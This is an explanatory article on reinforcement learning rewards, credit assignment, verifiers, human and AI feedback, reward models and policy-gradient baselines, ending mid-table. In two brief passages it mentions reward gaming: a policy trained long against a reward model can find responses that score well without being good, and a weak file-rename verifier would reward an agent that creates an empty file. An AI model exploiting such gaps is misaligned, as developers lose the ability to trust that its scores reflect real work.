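# Extrinsic rewards, delayed credit and counterfactual baselines in training AI agents

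## Rewards from outside the agent and the problem of credit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some setting, the outcome gets a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. Researchers have used the method for board games, arcade games, robots and stratospheric balloons, and more recently for the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

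A reward is only a score. A chess program that loses a game gets a zero, with no indication of which move was bad or what would have been better. In supervised learning, the other common way to train a neural network, each example comes with the right answer and the network learns to reproduce it. As Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that learns from scores can end up better than any human example it might have copied. But somebody, or some algorithm, has to work out what the agent did to earn the score. This can be hard because rewards often arrive long after the decisions that mattered, and they also reflect luck and what others did.

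### States, actions and returns

An agent's environment is everything it acts on. At each step t, the environment is in some state sₜ (the position of the pieces on a board, say) and the agent takes an action aₜ. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters. After the action, the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly at random, and the agent receives a reward rₜ, which may well be zero. A trajectory, also called an episode or rollout, is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one complete run. Many agents observe only part of the state. For example, a robot in a maze has a camera view but no floor plan, so its policy has to work from the history of its observations.

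Training aims at the whole run and not just the next reward. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there to the final step T:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗr_T

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so training slightly favours the quicker route. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of the rewards, which works when every run has a definite end.

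Chance enters through both the policy and the environment, so the same state can lead to many different returns. Three averages tame this. The state value V(s) is the average return when the agent starts in s and follows its current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when it first takes action a and follows the policy after that. The advantage A(s, a) is the gap between them. With E for the average over trajectories:

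V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action does better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The advantages in any one state add up to zero when each is weighted by how often the policy picks that action. All of these quantities depend on the policy and change with it, and in practice a training algorithm has to estimate them from the runs it has.

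*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example that shows why the advantage subtracts the state's value from the action's value. An agent first chooses between two branches. One leads to a reward of 1 whatever the agent does next, and the other leads to no reward. Choosing the rewarded branch has an action value of 1, and so does every later action on it. But the later actions have an advantage of zero and deserve no credit, because any other action would have done just as well. The first choice has a positive advantage as long as the policy sometimes picks the wrong branch.

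*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same vocabulary to language models at two scales. When a model answers a mathematics problem in one go, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward comes only at the end, for a correct answer. When a model works as an agent, browsing the web or repairing code, it makes more sense to treat a whole turn as one action, where a turn is a complete message or tool call followed by the environment's response. The model sees the conversation but only part of the web page or file system it is working with. Runs can be very long. In one software-repair setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The usual reward is a single mark for success or failure at the end.

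### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward comes from outside the agent and scores the task that somebody wants done. Examples include a game score, a passing software test and a person's rating. Most papers just say "reward" and use "extrinsic" mainly to draw a contrast. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) explains that researchers who study intrinsic reward call the original signal "extrinsic" to keep the two apart.

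An intrinsic reward is one that the agent's own machinery generates, usually to make it explore. Curiosity is the best-known kind. The agent carries a model that predicts what will happen next, and the size of the prediction error becomes a reward, so that unfamiliar places pay better than familiar ones. Another kind, empowerment, favours states from which the agent has the most control over what follows. Yu and colleagues give the common recipe for combining the two sources, a weighted sum:

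r = λr_int + (1 − λ)r_ext, with λ between 0 and 1

The intrinsic part is most useful where extrinsic rewards are rare, since it keeps the agent exploring until it finds one by chance. At λ = 1, the task reward drops out. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this setting on Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and several simulated worlds. The agents still made progress, probably because game designers tend to show players new scenery when they succeed. That link between novelty and success is not guaranteed in other tasks, such as completing a tax return.

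Whether a reward is extrinsic depends on whose goal it measures, and not much on where it is computed. If a second AI model grades an agent's work against a goal that a supervisor has set, the grade is still extrinsic, and Yu and colleagues classify it that way. Training with extrinsic rewards rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that anything we mean by a goal can be written as maximizing the expected sum of a single number. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if the number is exactly right, the agent still has to learn from it.

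### The credit assignment problem

Marvin Minsky gave the classic statement of this problem in 1961. A program that plays chess or checkers has a definite criterion of success, winning or losing, but each result depends on a vast number of internal decisions. If the program wins, Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" If there were a million decisions, each could be given a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this worked only in special cases where the parts hardly depend on one another, and that programs built that way could not solve much. He also quoted Allen Newell, who doubted that a win, loss or draw alone held enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available.

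Minsky cited Friedberg's machine, which was meant to learn to write programs, as a cautionary example. A generator produced 64 random instructions, the machine ran them, and every success strengthened the individual instructions in their positions. The machine learned a few extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit belongs to groups of instructions that work together, so rewarding them one at a time was bound to work badly.

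Later authors have reworded the problem many times without changing it much. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen versions and define the problem as estimating, from experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They also find that researchers disagree about which formula should measure that influence. The advantage is one of several candidates, and a measure that captures cause and effect is usually harder to learn than one that captures correlation.

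The phrase also covers three different problems. Assigning credit over time means working out which moments led to the result, such as whether the opening won the game or a trade of pieces forty moves later did. Assigning credit among agents means working out what each teammate contributed, for example when several robots share one score. Assigning credit within the network means working out which parameters mattered, since a policy may have billions of them and only some had much to do with the action it produced.

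Credit assignment over time is usually called temporal credit assignment. The meaning of "structural" varies more. Pignatelli and colleagues use it for the parameters of a network, and Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, uses it for the component structures or internal decisions behind an action. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, use it for the agents in a team. They also observe that one agent acting over many steps is mathematically much like a team whose members each act once. Methods for one problem can therefore be applied to the other.

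Backpropagation is the standard method for assigning credit within the network. It computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the quantity that training is meant to improve. It works the same way when the signal is misleading, so if the signal credits the wrong move or the wrong teammate, the parameters will shift in the wrong direction. Such errors have to be corrected before the signal reaches the network.

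### A key, ten apples and a door

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduces Key-to-Door, a small task designed at DeepMind that shows how hard assigning credit can be. The agent starts in a room with a key and gets no reward for picking it up. It then spends a while collecting apples, which give an immediate reward. At the end it reaches a door that opens only if it has the key, with a reward on the other side.

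A person would work this out in a few tries, but standard agents don't. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) reports that an agent trained with IMPALA, a widely used method, easily learned to collect the apples but never learned to take the key consistently. The delay only partly explains this failure. Hung and colleagues found that even a fairly simple agent could learn to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little from run to run, but it did progressively worse as they increased the variation.

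Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, sharpened the task with this in mind. In their high-variance version, chance sets the value of an apple at either 1 or 10 for the whole run, while the door pays only 1. Without the walking about, the task comes down to this:

- The agent takes the key with probability 0.5. There is no immediate reward.
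- It collects ten apples. They are all worth 1 or all worth 10, with equal odds, and the value stays the same throughout the run.
- It reaches the door, which pays 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not.

With no discounting, only four returns are possible.

| | Apples worth 1 | Apples worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Key taken | 11 | 101 |
| Key left behind | 10 | 100 |

In each column, taking the key adds exactly 1 to the return. Across each row, the return changes by 90 depending on the apples, which the agent doesn't control. The average return is 56 with the key and 55 without it, so the value of the starting state is 55.5 and taking the key has an advantage of 0.5.

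Those averages are easy to compute from the rules, but a training algorithm has to estimate them from runs. If we compare a random run in which the agent took the key with a random run in which it did not, half the time the apples have the same value in both, and the returns differ by 1, the correct amount. A quarter of the time, only the run with the key had the valuable apples, and the key appears to add 91 to the return. In the remaining quarter, only the run without the key had them, and the key appears to subtract 89 from it. These differences average out to 1, so the right answer can be found from enough runs, but they are very noisy, and the amount of noise, or variance, determines how many runs are needed.

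Two runs from the same column, one with the key and one without it, would be enough to settle the question. But each run happens only once, so the other run needed for a perfect comparison usually never took place.

Anyone who trains an agent on outside rewards has to work out where the reward comes from, which actions earned it, and what to compare it with. In this toy example, a designer set the rewards for apples and doors; for a coding agent, the reward may come from a test suite or a person choosing the better of two answers. The action that earned the reward here was one early choice that brought no reward at the time. The comparison matters because a return of 11 is far below the average of 55.5 but better than the 10 the agent would have got without the key.

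## Where rewards come from: environments, labels and human ratings

Every extrinsic reward is a number assigned to something that a program or a person can observe, such as a score on a screen, the last line of a solution or a robot turning the wrong way. Methods for assigning the number differ in how soon they produce it, how much work they take, and how much the number reveals about the agent's behaviour.

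### Game scores, tests and answer checkers

Games are the simplest case, because the score is already a number. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes two standard test problems. In Tetris, the reward is the number of lines cleared, so it comes in small amounts throughout the game. In Mountain Car, a car sits between two steep hills and has to go back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top. It gets −1 for every time step until it succeeds, so its return is the negative of the number of steps taken. Two cars that fail for the same number of steps get the same return, even if one almost reached the top. A simulator can compute such rewards with very little computation, but an agent may need thousands of games to learn from them.

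Most tasks have no built-in score, so somebody has to write a verifier, a program that checks the result. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a common arrangement. For a mathematics problem, the model has to put its final answer in a box so that a rule can find it and compare it with the known answer. For a programming problem, a compiler and test cases provide the feedback. DeepSeek used rules like these wherever it could because they are hard to manipulate.

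*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. Its reward for a response y to a prompt x is

v(x, y) = 10 if the response is verifiably correct, and 0 otherwise

The training set had 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems, for which the verifier checked for an exact match with the known answer. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a limit on length. Training improved test scores on all the targeted tasks, but the average across a wider set of evaluations did not always rise. The researchers also tried adding the score from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response. Adding this score gave worse results than using the verifier alone and seemed to introduce noise.

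*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took the method much further. It started from a model that had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated markers. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

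That model tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance dropped slightly.

A checker can also give partial credit. *DeepResearcher* (2025) trained an agent to answer questions by searching the web. A response in the wrong format gets −1, and any other response gets an F1 score, which measures how well its words overlap with those of a reference answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the agent answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", two of the agent's three words are in the reference (a precision of 0.67) and both reference words are in the answer (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.8 here. Word overlap works for short answers, but a long report can be correct while sharing few words with the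 reference.

For an agent that operates a computer, the result may be a changed file or setting, and not a piece of text. *UI-Mate* (2026) gives each task a verifier R that inspects the state of the environment. It has to satisfy two conditions:

R(starting state) = 0 and R(reference completion state) = 1

These conditions catch many mistakes, but not all. If the task is to rename a file, a verifier that only checks for the new name would meet both conditions, but it would also reward an agent that created an empty file with that name. *UI-Mate* therefore has a second stage that tests and repairs the verifiers. Writing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work because the instruction, starting state and reward all have to agree, so *UI-Mate* automates both stages.

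Research agents pose another difficulty because the facts they look up can change. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two systems that address different parts of this problem. Polar reconstructs exactly what the agent did, so that the reward is based on the real run rather than a logged summary. OpenWebRL checks answers against the live web rather than a saved copy. Neither is enough alone, because an agent can be rewarded for an outdated fact if the copy of the web is old, or for steps that never happened if the record of its run is faulty. According to the survey, developers usually release an agent's policy and training data without a version of the reward that others can run, so outsiders cannot check what the reward measured.

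By 2026, reinforcement learning accounted for a large and growing share of the computation used to train models after their initial training on text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) describes a popular recipe in which developers train several specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then train one final model to match all of them. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten.

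Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from the 2025 AIME, and a single score at the end covers all of those tokens. Running the check usually takes little effort or compute. Building the tasks and generating millions of long attempts take more.

### A label as a reward and as a target

Many answer checkers rely on labels, which are correct answers recorded in advance. A label can be used in two ways, one of which discards much of the label's information.

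Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, the label is C, and the model gives each option a probability of 0.25. In supervised learning, C is the target, and training raises its probability no matter which option the model would have picked. In reinforcement learning, the model picks an option, and the label is used only to score that pick. If the model picks C, it gets a 1, which shows that C is correct. If it picks A, it gets a 0, which rules out A but doesn't show whether B, C or D is correct.

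Using labels this way makes sense for harder problems, where the label covers only a small part of what the model has to produce. If the answer to a geometry problem is 42, the label doesn't include the page of working that leads to it. Supervised learning would need somebody to write out that working, which *DeepSeek-R1* argues is hard to do at scale and ties the model to human ways of reasoning. With a reward, the model can try its own working, and the checker checks only the final answer.

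*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out what this choice changes. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, added up over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to the right answer. Standard reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward maximizes the average of p over the questions. Maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised learning, maximizes the average of log p. Their gradients, the directions in which each method moves the parameters, are

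reinforcement learning: ∇p

maximum likelihood: ∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p

The factor 1/p makes a large difference on hard questions. A question the model gets right 1% of the time has a weight of 100 under maximum likelihood, and one it gets right half the time has a weight of 2. Under standard reinforcement learning, both have a weight of 1.

Nobody can compute log p directly for a long piece of reasoning, because there are too many possible chains to add up. The paper's method, MaxRL, approximates it by dividing the sum of the updates from successful attempts by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. The more attempts the model makes at each question, the closer this comes to maximum likelihood. In the paper's experiments, MaxRL outperformed GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, on all the models and tasks tested. But if the model never gets a question right, it learns nothing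 from the label, whereas a supervised learner could have used the label from the first example.

### Ratings from a person who is watching

A person can also supply the reward while the agent is acting. Knox and Stone designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) for people who can recognize good behaviour but may not be able to program it. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns from these key presses to predict how the trainer would rate each action in each state, and it then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

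TAMER treats each rating as a direct label on what the agent has just done and does not add up future ratings. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead. In effect, the trainer does most of the credit assignment. A much smaller problem remains because people take time to react, and by the time the trainer presses a key, a fast agent has moved on to another action.

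To deal with this, TAMER spreads each rating over the recent past. It assumes a probability density f for the trainer's reaction delay. An action that began t₂ seconds before the key press and ended t₁ seconds before it gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. The car took an action about every 0.15 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as a time step ends, the credit is divided among the time steps as follows.

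| Time before the key press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.375 |

TAMER gives the latest action no credit for the trainer's feedback, because the trainer could not have reacted to that action yet. If the trainer presses no key, TAMER does not update its predictions, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

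Nine people trained Tetris agents this way. By the third game, their agents cleared 66 lines per game on average. A comparable algorithm that learned from the game score needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. In the long run, however, learning from the score produced better agents. A genetic algorithm cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games, although it made no progress in the first 500. Most of the human trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents further. In Mountain Car, the advantage of human training was smaller, and an algorithm that learned from the built-in reward caught up after about five attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

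Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing a forbidden area, rating every step from −50 to 50. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, one group's dog walked straight through the forbidden area (bad), another's took a detour (alright), and the third's took the shortest permitted route (good). In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the ratings of that round's first step, which was identical in all three groups.

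| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but the first group clearly differed from both.

This pattern resembles the advantage, which also depends on what the policy usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 if the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −5 if it nearly always takes the best. Once an agent reliably takes the best action, that action's advantage shrinks towards zero, much as trainers stop praising a skill that the learner has mastered.

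MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a second network that estimates how much better or worse than expected the agent is doing. COACH uses the person's rating instead of a critic. A positive rating makes recent actions more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, in proportion to the rating's size. The algorithm applies each rating to actions from about 0.2 seconds earlier and keeps a fading record of older actions so that they also get some of the credit.

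A trainer used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills. It also tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still in front of a ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. Later, when the robot correctly stayed still, the trainer pressed the button only once, and the robot promptly moved forward. TAMER had treated the smaller reward as a correction to its earlier, higher prediction. Under COACH, any positive rating strengthens the behaviour.

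The robot results are a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how COACH worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to agents that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft. But people do not always rate an agent relative to its current skill. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues analysed three kinds of feedback a trainer might plausibly give, including feedback that matches the advantage, and found that the original COACH can end up with a poor policy under all three. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for each of them.

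Live ratings arrive within about a second, sooner than almost any other reward for a long task. But they require a person's constant attention, so they can't be used for training runs with millions of attempts.

### Comparisons and reward models

A reward model gets around this limit by learning from a modest number of human judgements and then rating everything else. The judgements are usually comparisons. People find it hard to say whether a poem deserves a 6 or a 7, and two people may use the scale differently, but most can say which of two poems they prefer.

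To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each item i has a hidden score rᵢ, and that the probability of a judge preferring item i to item j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With equal scores, the probability is 0.5. With a difference of 1 it is 0.73, and with a difference of 3 it is 0.95.

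In Lambert's account of the standard design, the reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that reads its internal state at the last token and outputs a single number. Training shows it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that the judge chose (c) and one that the judge rejected (r). The quantity to minimize is the loss

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. It then assigns a probability of 0.73 to the judge's choice, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one in both cases, but the gradient on the scores is about 2.7 times as large when the order is wrong.

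This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave all the probabilities and the loss unchanged. A score of 2 is therefore good or bad only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) brought learning rewards from human comparisons to deep reinforcement learning. People watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network trained to predict their choices supplied the reward. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

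InstructGPT, which OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT, made the method standard for language models. According to Lambert, its training had three stages. First, the model learned to follow instructions by training on about 10,000 examples, most written by people. Next, the developers trained a reward model on comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model was trained on about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored each response once it was complete.

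Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. At those prices, 33,000 comparisons would cost from $33,000 to more than $330,000. Once trained on them, the reward model can score any number of responses for only the cost of running it.

Reward models can also learn from other kinds of judgements. An outcome reward model learns from solutions marked as correct or incorrect and estimates the chance that a new one is right, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Every reward model only approximates what the judges wanted, so a policy that trains against one for long enough can find responses that score well without being good. For this reason, *DeepSeek-R1* used no neural reward model for reasoning problems. It did use them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage.

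### AI judges and rubrics

An AI model can replace the human judge in a comparison. Lambert estimates that a judgement from a leading model costs less than one cent, at least a hundred times less than a human one. Anthropic introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" along with its method Constitutional AI. In this method, a model chooses between two responses according to a written principle, and its choice replaces a human preference.

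*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek prepared the data to train its reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each pair of responses four times, shuffling their order because a model may favour whichever response comes first. It then averaged the four scores, dropped pairs whose scores were too close, and made sure that the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, which left 66,000 pairs.

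Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. Collecting more comparisons averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias they all share, so an AI judge that slightly prefers its own style will pass that preference on to every model it helps train. Lambert reports that AI labs still regard human data as a major advantage.

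A rubric breaks quality down into separate criteria, which makes the judge's task more specific. In one of Lambert's examples, a model must suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition, and the rubric has ten criteria. Some are strict, such as naming exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods, and others are looser, such as using engaging language. An AI judge marks the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. In a simple version with three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 1, a response that meets only the first and last would get (5 + 1) / 9 ≈ 0.67.

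Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a report or giving advice. Developers usually have an AI model write a separate rubric for each prompt, which adds to the cost. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training with rubrics also depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses that dependence by training the judge. Medium-sized language models often struggle to follow long rubrics and fill in structured forms. The researchers had several leading models apply the same rubric to the same responses and took the median mark for each criterion as correct. They trained a smaller judge with two verifiable rewards, one for filling in the form properly and one for matching the expected marks and values. Using the median limits the effect of a single model's mistake,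 but the smaller judge will still learn any mistake that most of the models share.

### How much a reward reveals

Information theory offers a way to compare these sources. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a check with probability p, the result contains on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

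A pass/fail result provides the most information on average, 1 bit, when the model passes 50% of the time. The average falls to 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 25%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. If the model always passes or always fails, the result provides no information because it was predictable.

In the multiple-choice question, 0.81 bits is the average amount a learner gains by guessing and seeing only its score. With four equally likely options, a right guess gives the full 2 bits, but this happens only a quarter of the time. A wrong guess rules out one option, which gives 0.42 bits. A supervised learner is shown the correct answer, so it gets 2 bits every time.

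A pass or fail gives at most one bit of information about which answers were correct, which is very little for a long attempt. The 5.3 million attempts used to train the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* could have provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. At 23,000 tokens per attempt, a pass or fail provides less than one twenty-thousandth of a bit per token.

| Source | When it arrives | Main cost | Most information |
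|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, pass or fail | End of the run | Building tasks and checks | 1 bit per trajectory |
| Label as a target, four options | With each example | Recording the right answers | 2 bits per question |
| Live key press | Within about a second | A person's constant attention | 1.6 bits per time step (approve, disapprove or nothing) |
| Human comparison | Before the policy trains on it | $1 to over $10 each | 1 bit per pair |
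| Rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria | End of the response | Writing rubrics and running a judge | 10 bits, or 3.5 once added up with equal weights |

Adding the rubric's ten marks into one total discards most of their information, because a response with seven marks gets the same reward whichever three criteria it failed. A reward model's scores can have many decimal places, but it learns about the judges' preferences only from their comparisons. The 900 backflip comparisons provided at most 900 bits of information about those preferences.

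These figures are upper limits, and they count information about luck the same way as information about the agent's choices. In the Key-to-Door task, an observer who knows the rules and saw whether the agent took the key still learns one bit from the return, all of it about the value of the apples.

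## How a reward changes a policy, and what a baseline does

Backpropagation needs a formula to differentiate, and no formula connects a policy's parameters to a game score or a test result. The policy's actions are sampled at random, and the training algorithm usually has no access to the environment's rules. Policy gradient methods instead use sampled runs alone to estimate how a small change in the parameters would change the average return. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. Baselines began as a way to reduce that noise, but they also have other effects.

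### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, P(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ under the current policy, and G(τ) for its return. Training tries to maximize the average return:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ), summed over all possible trajectories

Changing θ changes the probabilities of trajectories but not their returns, so the gradient of J is the sum of ∇P(τ) G(τ) over all trajectories. There are far too many trajectories to compute this sum directly. Averaging ∇P(τ) G(τ) over many runs of the agent doesn't estimate it either, because each trajectory occurs with probability P(τ), so the average weights each term by an extra factor of P(τ).

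Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, use a standard identity to supply the missing weight. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so

∇P(τ) = P(τ) ∇log P(τ)

With this substitution, the gradient becomes an average over runs:

∇J = Σ P(τ) G(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[G(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

The probability of a trajectory is a long product. It contains the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each new state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. This leaves

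∇J = E[G(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

An algorithm can compute everything inside the brackets without a model of the environment. It observes the return, and backpropagation gives ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of the action the agent took.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a family of learning rules called REINFORCE. After each run, the rule changes the parameters by

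Δθ = α (G(τ) − b) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where α is a small step size and b is a baseline, which can be zero. The name is an acronym for the parts of this formula, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". Williams proved that the average update is exactly α∇J. A high return makes every action in the run more likely, and a return below the baseline makes every action less likely.

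The logarithm also corrects for how often the policy picks each action. Since ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π, a rare action gets a larger update when it occurs. Without this correction, a common action would gain probability just because the agent tried it more often.

Williams found that learning was especially slow with this rule for whole episodes. This did not surprise him, because the rule spreads credit or blame evenly over all the steps of an episode.

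### Crediting an action only with later rewards

Some of that spreading is easy to remove. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so those rewards shouldn't count for or against it. The proof depends on one fact, which Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (first published in 2001), prove in a line. In any state, the log-probability gradient averages to zero over the policy's own choices:

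Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so raising some must lower others by the same total.

Now take a reward that the agent received before step t. By the time it chooses aₜ, that reward is just a number. Multiplying ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) by a number that doesn't depend on aₜ still gives an average of zero. Earlier rewards therefore add noise to the estimate but nothing to its average, and the algorithm can leave them out:

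∇J = E[Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here Gₜ is the undiscounted return from step t onwards. Williams mentioned this improvement in 1992 but omitted the details. With a discount factor γ below 1, the exact formula also multiplies the term for step t by γᵗ. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) note in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* that most implementations leave out this factor, so their gradient differs slightly from the true one.

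### Why a baseline does not change the average

The same fact justifies subtracting a baseline. Let b(s) be any number that may depend on the state but not on the action the agent takes there. Its contribution to the average update is

E[b(s) ∇log π(a | s)] = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) × 0 = 0

It follows that

∇J = E[Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

for every choice of b. The baseline could be zero, the average of past returns, a network's estimate of V(s) or a number somebody made up, and the expected gradient would be the same. In statistics, a quantity that averages to zero and cancels some of the noise in an estimate is called a control variate.

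The baseline must not depend on the action taken. If an algorithm used a run's own return as its baseline, every difference would be zero and the policy would never change. Williams allowed a running average of past rewards as a baseline, but only if it excluded the current reward.

### The key and the apples again

The agent's only choice in the simplified Key-to-Door task is whether to take the key, so its policy needs only one parameter, θ. The agent takes the key with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If y is 1 when the agent takes the key and 0 when it doesn't, the gradient of the log-probability is y − p, as Williams showed. At θ = 0, p is 0.5, so the gradient is +0.5 if the agent takes the key and −0.5 if it doesn't.

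The average return is 56 with the key and 55 without it, or 55 + p overall. Its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25. This is the true gradient, and a training algorithm has to recover it from runs that look like this:

| Run | Return | Update, no baseline | Update, baseline 55.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, apples worth 1 | 11 | +5.5 | −22.25 |
| Key, apples worth 10 | 101 | +50.5 | +22.75 |
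| No key, apples worth 1 | 10 | −5 | +22.75 |
| No key, apples worth 10 | 100 | −50 | −22.25 |
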